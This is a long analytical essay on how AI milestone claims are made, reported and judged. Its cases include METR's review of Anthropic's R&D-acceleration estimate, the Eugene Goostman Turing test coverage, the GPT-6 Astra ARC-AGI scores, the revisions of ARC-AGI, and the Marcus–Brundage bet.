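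In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

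According to Brinsa, METR thought that describing this result as roughly two would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. An estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 and too uncertain to support a flat "not yet", and it would have been accurate to say "about two, and possibly more" instead.

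This was an underclaim, but it isn't clear that the company made it to avoid duties. Independent researchers, who had no duties to avoid, also expected too little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic also admitted that it had been late to notice earlier accelerations, which suggests honest error. However, the caveat about exceeding two was in the private report but not in the public sentence, which means somebody at Anthropic knew about uncertainty that the company did not disclose publicly.

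### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR published a longer study on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

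Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

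The result also depends on the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic's index understated its earlier models, which would make the later growth look larger. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look fast. Its safety policy compares progress with the *fastest* sustained period before AI contributed much. If METR used a different period, doubling its baseline would not necessarily meet the policy's threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the study, nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

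METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain and that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives a much more impressive figure for the same change, reporting that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. An informal staff poll gave an even larger number, but METR treated it as very loose evidence.

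| What someone measured at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Employees' average guess at how much faster AI makes them at their own work | About 12 times |
| Growth rate of the benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

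These figures are compatible because engineers can write code faster and still have to wait for experiments to finish, and extra code may do little to improve a model. Cotra tried to connect the poll with METR's estimate. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumed that discoveries depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour would have to increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

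Ten is close to the poll's twelve, but the match depends heavily on assuming equal shares. If labour contributed 70% and computing power 30%, the same calculation would give about three to five times before the final adjustment. The calculation shows that twelve is possible but doesn't establish that it is right. It also shows how widely a company's choice of figures can range. Anthropic could truthfully put "eight times" in an essay about the future of AI and a number below two in a safety report.

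Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Its conclusion is still better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because Anthropic's control over what METR could publish did not extend to what METR concluded.

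### Crossing a threshold on expectations

On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 9 November, it said in the technical documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, five days after METR's reports, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) pointed out that the last two statements could both be true, because one was about a single model and the other about where the company's research was heading.

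The dates don't show that METR's publication caused the change. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's reports, so it presumably saw them before 5 November, and its staff had been discussing the same data with the evaluators since August. The company may also have learned something new about its next model.

The policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, so Anthropic can claim the milestone before it happens, even though that sounds like an overclaim. A low bar is also sensible for a warning if an early one prevents a great deal of harm and a false alarm does little harm. The public may then want to hear the warning even when the chance is small, whereas in the opening model a company that announces at 9% confidence misleads people for its own benefit. The company has to describe such a warning as a forecast, which Anthropic did.

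Anthropic's forecast could still prove wrong. If its index grows through 2027 as fast as it did before October 2025, the company will have declared the threshold met too early. If growth stays near double that rate, the remaining dispute will be about how much of the growth came from AI, and most of the evidence on that is still redacted.

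## How does a claim change in the press, and what does the public come to believe?

Most people hear about a milestone from the news and never see a prospectus or a risk report. Before the claim reaches them, a press officer, a reporter and a headline writer may each have shortened it. In two cases, from 2014 and 2026, the records are good enough to show which qualifications were dropped. It is much harder to establish what readers came to believe.

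### The Reading press release

The news that a computer had passed the Turing test began with a University of Reading press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). The university had organised the contest, in which the chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy, and issued the release the day after the contest ended.

| What the university wrote | What had happened |
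|---|---|
| Eugene was a "supercomputer" (first version only) | Eugene was a chatbot program |
| A computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time | Turing gave that figure as a forecast and did not make it a pass mark |
| Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human | Ten of 30 judges failed to mark it as a machine, and some may only have been unsure |
| "No computer has ever achieved this, until now" | A 2011 report credited another chatbot, Cleverbot, with convincing 59% of its judges |

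Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* quoted the original wording and listed 15 headlines that followed. None attributed the claim to the university or gave Eugene's score. Three repeated the word "supercomputer", and only five mentioned the boy or teenager. Techdirt picked these headlines as bad examples, so they don't show how typical such coverage was, but the list includes headlines from The Guardian, The Washington Post and NBC News.

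The release gave the number of judges, the length of the conversations, the score and the boy's age, so reporters had enough information to be more careful. They could have worked out that the milestone rested on ten people's verdicts after a five-minute chat.

Within days the science writer Simon Singh complained to the university's vice-chancellor. He published the resulting exchange in *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release*. Singh partly blamed journalists but thought the release had started the problem with phrases such as "historic milestone".

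Huma Shah, who coordinated the contest, replied that the critics had misunderstood Turing. Shah also called Eugene's performance "not unusual or unexpected", since the program had convinced 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it undermines the press release, because the latest result looked historic only for crossing the 30% line. Eugene had improved slowly, reaching 33% after six years, and with samples this small it may not have improved at all.

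The university's head of news, Charles Heymann, wrote that his team had agreed the text of the release with the academics. He added that "journalists are not automatons", and that dozens of them had interviewed the organiser, Kevin Warwick, or Eugene's designer and could have challenged the result. He was right about that, but he also told Singh that people dispute whether the Turing test has a pass mark at all, and the university had left that dispute out of the release. The university corrected the word "supercomputer" and stood by the rest.

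### Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, reporters could find the missing qualification the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation published both of the model's scores, 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. Its social media post with both scores already had 293,000 views when *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced it that day.

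OpenAI, however, put the 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch post. Many news stories then compared that figure with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. On 6 September, the technology site The Next Web (TNW) admitted that it had done the same: "That comparison ran widely, and it ran here." Its launch story had not mentioned the harness, and a follow-up about AGI had described human parity on the same basis. With the standard harness for both models, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

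TNW conceded slightly too much about parity, because the claim came from ARC Prize itself, which had written that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" in how few actions it needed. ARC Prize had measured this with the more favourable harness, so the follow-up did need to mention the harness.

Another comparison mixed scores from different sets of games. *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026), on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, described the result as a jump from 0.51% half a year earlier to 99.9%, far above a human average of 48%. The 0.51% dates from the test's launch in March. The 48% is OpenAI's estimate for the average person on the public games, but Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones.

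The test's creator, François Chollet, had anticipated this problem in July. The Decoder reported that he would accept different settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". OpenAI disclosed the changed settings in a footnote, where a hurried reporter could easily miss them.

Headlines about AGI were more careful than those of 2014 because they attributed the claim. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios and VentureBeat both quoted the phrase in their headlines, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). The two stories appeared seven seconds apart, and Franzen had received OpenAI's launch materials in advance. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) explained that the company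 was not officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal view.

A headline of the form "OpenAI says X" is accurate whether or not X is true, so a reporter can publish it after checking only the quotation. Readers may later remember the claim but forget who made it.

### What happens when a press release exaggerates

Two cases are too few to show whether exaggeration usually starts with the source or with the reporter. The best evidence on that comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article.

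| Type of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News that contained it when the release did | News that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were about 3.4 times as likely to exaggerate advice when the press release had done so, 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate causal claims, and nearly nine times as likely to turn animal results into human ones. Sumner and colleagues also gave odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56, which are easy to misread as how many times likelier the news was to exaggerate. For causal claims, the odds of exaggeration were 81 to 19 when the release exaggerated and 18 to 82 when it didn't, and dividing the first by the second gives about 20.

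The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may both be tempted to overstate some findings. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015. The pattern was almost identical for causal claims (82% against 16%) and similar for animal research, but it disappeared for advice. The researchers suspected this was because their definition of exaggerated advice included sensible warnings that press officers had added.

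Exaggeration brought the British universities little or no extra coverage. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues found 57% and 56%. But they also cited a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, so it remains unclear whether exaggeration increases coverage.

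*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that tested whether changing a press release changes the news. The researchers received 312 releases from nine British press offices shortly before publication. For a random selection, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For another random selection, which overlapped with the first, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could accept or refuse the suggestions.

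Among the 2,257 news stories that followed, 56% of headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had set out to correct the press release's claims, compared with 52% when they had not. The difference was small but statistically significant. The stories' main claims matched the evidence 62% and 60% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial was a weak test because it changed so few releases. Of the 144 in the groups due to receive corrected claims, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices accepted changes to 35 of the remaining 59, so only about a quarter of the 144 changed. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their final wording, 60% of headlines matched the evidence if the release did, and 32% if it did not. That comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, because press officers who accept cautious wording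 may differ in other ways from those who refuse it.

Two other results matter for AI. Cautious wording did not reduce coverage, since 55% of releases reached the news whether or not their claims included the suggested changes. Stories also tended to leave out caveats, even when the release included them. When a release explained whether its study could show cause and effect, only about 20% of the resulting stories did too, and none did when the release gave no explanation.

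The percentages do not transfer to AI, because Sumner and colleagues needed a peer-reviewed article to compare each release with, and AI developers often announce a result without one. The University of Reading issued its release before the contest's organisers had submitted a paper, and Eon Systems explained its methods two days after announcing the virtual fly that went viral. Reporters covering such announcements have less to check a claim against than health reporters do, so they probably depend on the source's wording at least as much. The finding about coverage may apply even more to a company like OpenAI, whose new models make news however modestly it describes them. But OpenAI also writes for customers and investors, and none of these studies measured how they respond to bold claims.

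### Who gets quoted in news about AI

Studies of AI coverage have mostly counted sources and measured tone. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes the institute's 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics.

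The institute's own figure later changed. Writing as its director in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen said that industry supplied 33% of the individual *sources*, whereas the original summary had said 33% of the *articles*. The general conclusion is the same either way. Nielsen also cited a review of 30 studies, most of which found coverage of AI largely positive.

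A newer count suggests an even larger role for industry. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined articles about AI in The New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, while civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. The study covers one newspaper over three months and does not give the number of articles. A high share of industry voices is also partly unavoidable in stories about what companies have done.

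Companies can influence who can comment on launch day. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, complained that enthusiasts had got to try Astra before its release and sceptics had not. Reporters who wanted an independent opinion from someone who had used the model therefore had mostly enthusiasts to choose from.

The tone of coverage varies between countries. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. They estimated that 33.1% of North American articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in China, India and the Middle East. But in a sample of 4,000 articles on other subjects, the North American share was 40.8%. North American outlets were therefore more negative than the others in general, and less negative about AI than about other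 subjects.

An article's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy, since an alarming article may credit a system with powers it lacks and an enthusiastic one may be right. None of these studies counted how often reporters had checked a developer's claim. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Felix Simon, who has studied AI and the news at Oxford, said that reporters tend to accept such claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, said that there was a lack of follow-up reporting on whether products had worked. Both are well placed to judge, but these are impressions that a count could prove wrong.

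### Do readers believe it?

There is fairly good evidence, at least in health coverage, that news stories repeat exaggerations, but little evidence that such stories give people false beliefs about AI.

The most careful experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of wording. In early 2026, Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version with human-like language, for example that nobody understands how the models "think", where the other half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions such as whether AI would match human doctors and whether people might lose control of it.

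Of the 815 people in the analysis, 718 read one of these four texts, and the human-like wording, which changed only a few verbs, had little or no effect on their views. The other 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially, so a single reading session can change what people think about AI. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still build up over years of reading. They also kept the facts the same in both versions, whereas an overclaim such as "passed the Turing test" changes the facts reported.

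Other experiments suggest that a text's message matters more than its verbs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports that presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people read a positive or a negative news article about factory robots. The slant accounted for about 38% of the variation in their combined ratings of the article. That is a large effect, but the ratings measured what readers thought of the article, not what they believed robots could do.

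Some readers may be easier to sway than others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2021 experiment with a nationally representative American sample. In that experiment, people with lower comprehension were more susceptible to negative framing. The review also links differences in coverage across Europe to differences in public opinion, but newspapers may reflect their readers' opinions as well as shape them.

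People can also misjudge AI without being misled by the press. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much AI helped them with simple tasks and underestimated how often they would use it. Asked for another word for "enjoy", 54% used AI, although almost nobody had expected to. Researchers who find mistaken beliefs about AI in a survey therefore can't simply attribute them to news coverage.

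A more direct experiment would use a real milestone story. One group could read that Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%, and another the same story with both of Astra's scores and the names of the harnesses. Researchers would then ask each group how well Astra would do at some unfamiliar task, and ask again a month later. If the two groups' answers barely differed, leaving out the harnesses would hardly affect public understanding, though it would still matter to specialists.

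It is also unclear how many people the corrections reached in these two cases. TNW did not say how many people read its original stories or its admission, and the two audiences may have differed. ARC Prize's post had 293,000 views, but there is no matching figure for the stories that gave only the higher score. Some outlets later reported the result correctly, such as the news site EconoTimes, which put both scores in a headline on 28 October, eight weeks after the launch.

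### When debunking goes too far

Readers who see one claim after another discredited might start to dismiss them all, which would be a mistake if many were sound. In a hypothetical set of 100 milestone claims, 60 of them true, a reader who dismissed every claim would be wrong 60 times, compared with 40 for a reader who believed every claim.

Some debunking invites this reaction. Techdirt was right about the Reading press release, but it also called the whole idea of the Turing test "kind of a joke". A reader who remembered that would have been badly prepared for 2025, when judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. The headline of TNW's correction had a similar fault. It credited Astra's score to the harness and "not the model", although the article itself called the gain on the standard harness "an enormous jump". ARC Prize, which had an interest in protecting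 its test's reputation for difficulty, called Astra a "step-function change".

A critic can reject an overclaim and still acknowledge the advance. On launch day, Marcus wrote that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance and its test result was impressive, but that the result did not prove AGI. Acknowledging the advance was easier for him than for some other sceptics, because ARC Prize had found Astra building explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for years.

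These examples cannot show whether debunking makes people dismiss genuine advances. Participants in the experiment by Hou and colleagues reacted strongly to the catastrophe articles, so a forceful dismissal could plausibly change opinions too, but nobody in that study read one. Researchers could test this by showing one group several debunked claims and another group unrelated news, then giving both a well-supported result, such as OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. If the first group trusted the proof less, even after reading how a computer had checked it, the debunking would have done harm. If the group became warier only of claims without evidence, it would have learned something useful.

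## When is it fair to change the test after a machine passes it?

Readers wary of milestone claims may respond to the next success by asking for a harder test. AI researchers have complained about this for half a century. They call it the "AI effect", meaning that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The complaint is sometimes justified, but a machine can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure, and then people do need a harder one.

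### The AI effect

The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the complaint its best-known wording in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence "is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler's *CV* gives his words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and therefore need another name for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

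*The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) argues that critics who change the test after a machine passes it are being unfair. It quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who noticed that whenever early researchers got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" said it wasn't thinking. Nobody had argued beforehand that checkers needed no thought. If critics decide what counts as intelligence only after seeing what machines can do, no result can prove them wrong.

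Critics can also apply a double standard to explanations. People often call a program "just computation" once they understand how it works, but by that reasoning human thought would no longer count as thought once neuroscientists explained it.

Krašovec argues that people deny machines are intelligent because they experience their own intelligence as self-awareness. Calling a machine intelligent therefore feels like calling it aware, and they are sure it isn't. That may explain some critics' motives, but it doesn't show that their arguments are wrong. Krašovec also calls early AI programs unintelligent because they only applied preset rules, which is close to what McCorduck's chorus said. So even a defender of machine intelligence can later decide that a success meant less than it seemed to.

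### Passing by an unexpected route

In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of stories and aphorisms by a program called Racter. It would have met the milestone "a computer writes a published book", although it probably found a publisher only because a computer had written it. Chess misled more people. It looked like a good measure of general reasoning because strong human players reason and plan, but Deep Blue won by searching huge numbers of positions and could do nothing but play chess.

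A machine can pass a test by an unexpected method and still have the ability being tested, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. Whether it has the ability depends on whether the method also works on other tasks that the ability should cover. Critics who say "that isn't real reasoning" should therefore be able to name something that a real reasoner could do and this system can't.

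Some critics never accepted the test in the first place. In The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, one explains that he still denies that computers think, however amazing their feats, because they do only what people know how to order them to do. He isn't changing the test, because he never agreed that any feat would prove a computer thinks. But his argument is weaker against programs that learn, since nobody could have written out the strategy that the Go program KataGo learned.

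### Four conditions for a fair revision

The essay *Summits and Goalposts* borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit what they had already seen, and predicted nothing new. Critics of AI can respond to a surprising success in either way. To revise a test fairly, they should:

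1. say what the old test missed, by naming something the system still can't do;
2. publish the new criterion before anyone has results on it;
3. acknowledge what the system achieved;
4. apply the same standard to humans.

Promoters should meet these conditions too, because they can weaken a test as easily as critics can toughen it. The organisers who treated Turing's 30% forecast as a pass mark never explained what was wrong with his own criterion. OpenAI did better in July 2026, when it identified a specific fault in ARC Prize's harness and published its preferred settings five weeks before Astra's results.

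### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are a good case to judge by these conditions because their designers have replaced them twice. The table uses 85%, the score that won the contest's main prize, as a rough mark of saturation.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | 24 March 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| Task | Work out a rule from a few coloured grids | The same, with rules that take more thought | Learn a small game without instructions |
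| What the previous version missed | – | Deliberate, multi-step reasoning | Exploring, setting goals and planning |
| Early scores | About 5% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
| First score of 85% or more | December 2024 (o3) | April 2026 (GPT-5.5) | September 2026 (Astra, with OpenAI's memory features) |
| Time from launch | About 5 years | 13 months | 5 months |

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted longest. *ARC-AGI-2*, the technical report on its successor, says the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, after developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* collected objections to the test. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, thought it might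 only measure image recognition, since older language models could solve similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words. A system with enough computing power could also generate many answers and pick the best, and o3 cost between about $30 and $3,000 per puzzle.

ARC Prize launched the second version three months after o3's result. The best evidence that this was fair is that people found the new puzzles about as hard as the old ones, while o3 did much worse on them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the first version's public evaluation puzzles. On the second version, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, ordinary people averaged 60% and o3 scored 3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people were different and o3 was running at a medium setting when it scored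 3%. Still, a drop that large suggests the old test had missed something.

Part of the drop was deliberate, since the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A low score on a new ARC test therefore shows that its designers have found a weakness, but not how much that weakness matters elsewhere.

The ARC Prize Foundation timed its new test well. It published lessons from a preview of the third version in August 2025, long before any system had beaten the second. That December, it reported that the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on the second version. A system that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers reached 54%. TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*, a table of reported scores, dates GPT-5.5's 85% to 23 April 2026, a month after the third version came out. The foundation also acknowledged progress, calling o3's score a "breakthrough"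 and Astra's a major milestone.

Its treatment of humans is less fair. It credits humans with 100% on the second version, but as with the third, this means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. On the second version, they did so in two attempts or fewer. About nine or ten people usually tried each puzzle. If each of ten people had a 60% chance of solving it, at least two would succeed 99.8% of the time. In that case, a model that scored 60% would have matched the average person but still looked 40 points behind "humans".

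The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that once a test has a target and prize money, laboratories will work on it until they reach the target. Some evidence suggests that narrow methods can solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the second version's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. They see this as a modest degree of fluid intelligence, but a critic could equally conclude that some of the puzzles don't require much. Such methods may solve many more puzzles when combined with others. Faisal reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% on the second version's private puzzles with open-source programs that run offline. The best scored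 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

Case and Danger describe the planned fourth version as a test of open-ended innovation. If the foundation publishes the test before any model has a score, it will be a fair new challenge, though low scores on it will not invalidate models' results on the first three versions.

### A bet on ten tasks

A sceptic and an enthusiast can also agree on a criterion before either knows the result. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AI forecasts in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Marcus later found someone willing to bet against him, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. None of the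 tasks involves physical work, and using a completely separate system for each one would not count.

There is no agreed count yet. The last column gives a judgement based on public evidence up to December 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | No trial under the bet's rules | Likely, but untested |
| Answer questions about new novels that go beyond the literal text | No trial under the bet's rules | Likely, but untested |
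| Write short biographies and obituaries with no obvious invented facts | Astra's 4.2% hallucination rate on an OpenAI test, which measured something else | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results; GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed | Probably |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Praise from a legal software company, but no error count | Unclear |
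| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No trial under the bet's rules | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | No accepted example | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No accepted example | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | The mathematics results of 2026 | Arguably |
| Turn published proofs into formal ones | Astra's Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof | Probably |

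The Pokémon result comes from OpenAI. Both that result and the ARC games are evidence of quick learning, but neither tests fast action games, and the task covers "almost any" game.

Judges could reasonably accept three tasks as complete now, and more might follow quickly if somebody ran the trials. But Brundage can lose only two of the ten. If no AI writes a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, all eight other tasks have to succeed, including the discovery. The Navier–Stokes proof might not count as that discovery, because the bet's suggested limit is about $1 million of computing per task and OpenAI's executives put the proof's cost in the millions. Another of the year's proofs might fall within the limit.

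Marcus and Brundage have already revised the proof task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, all of which the AI must convert, and limited how much background reading each paper may require. They made these changes in public but left the number of extra pages "TBA". The judges will also have to decide whether a conversion counts if the AI silently repairs a mistake in the original, as Astra did in the experiment by Bastounis and colleagues.

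If AI does fewer than eight tasks, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it does eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charity. More importantly, they agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

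### What counts as "weakly general AI"?

A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to meet four requirements, all supposedly easy for a typical college graduate. In three of them, details of the wording could decide the answer:

- **School mathematics.** The system must score at or above the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. But its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model that proves new theorems could easily get the score, yet be ineligible because its developer trained it on a large part of the internet.
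- **An old video game.** The system must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. A capable model might fail to qualify simply because nobody has run this test. One person betting on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* chose "no" because of this requirement and the demand for a unified system.
- **A Turing test.** The system must reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest requirement because it is the only adversarial one. Past Loebner judges had asked questions meant to expose a lack of common sense, and the site's administrators took that into account when they interpreted the rule. GPT-4.5's success with ordinary judges might therefore not count.

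Someone could relax these rules now to reflect their spirit, but forecasters who relied on the exact wording could fairly complain. A looser question can resolve much earlier. *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* listed some personal tasks, required one AI that could do more than five of them without much careful prompting, and resolved as "yes" for 2025.

Leaving out the definition is worse. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Much of the 23-year gap may come from different meanings of "AGI."

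### Who has predicted AI better?

It is easy to make either side look foolish by choosing its worst predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions", and by September 2026 it had scored one as right and four as wrong. All five predicted that AI would achieve something, so the score doesn't measure how accurate sceptics' predictions were.

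Choosing predictions by their deadline is fairer. Each prediction in the table had a deadline at the end of 2025 and a result that someone could try to check. They come from the ledger, from *2025 in AI predictions*, and from a market on a bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Enthusiast | Right |
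| Elon Musk: AI is probably smarter than any single human | Enthusiast | Mostly wrong |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Enthusiast | Wrong, according to the ledger |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | Enthusiast | Wrong, according to the ledger, but the wording is vague |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | Enthusiast | Did not happen |
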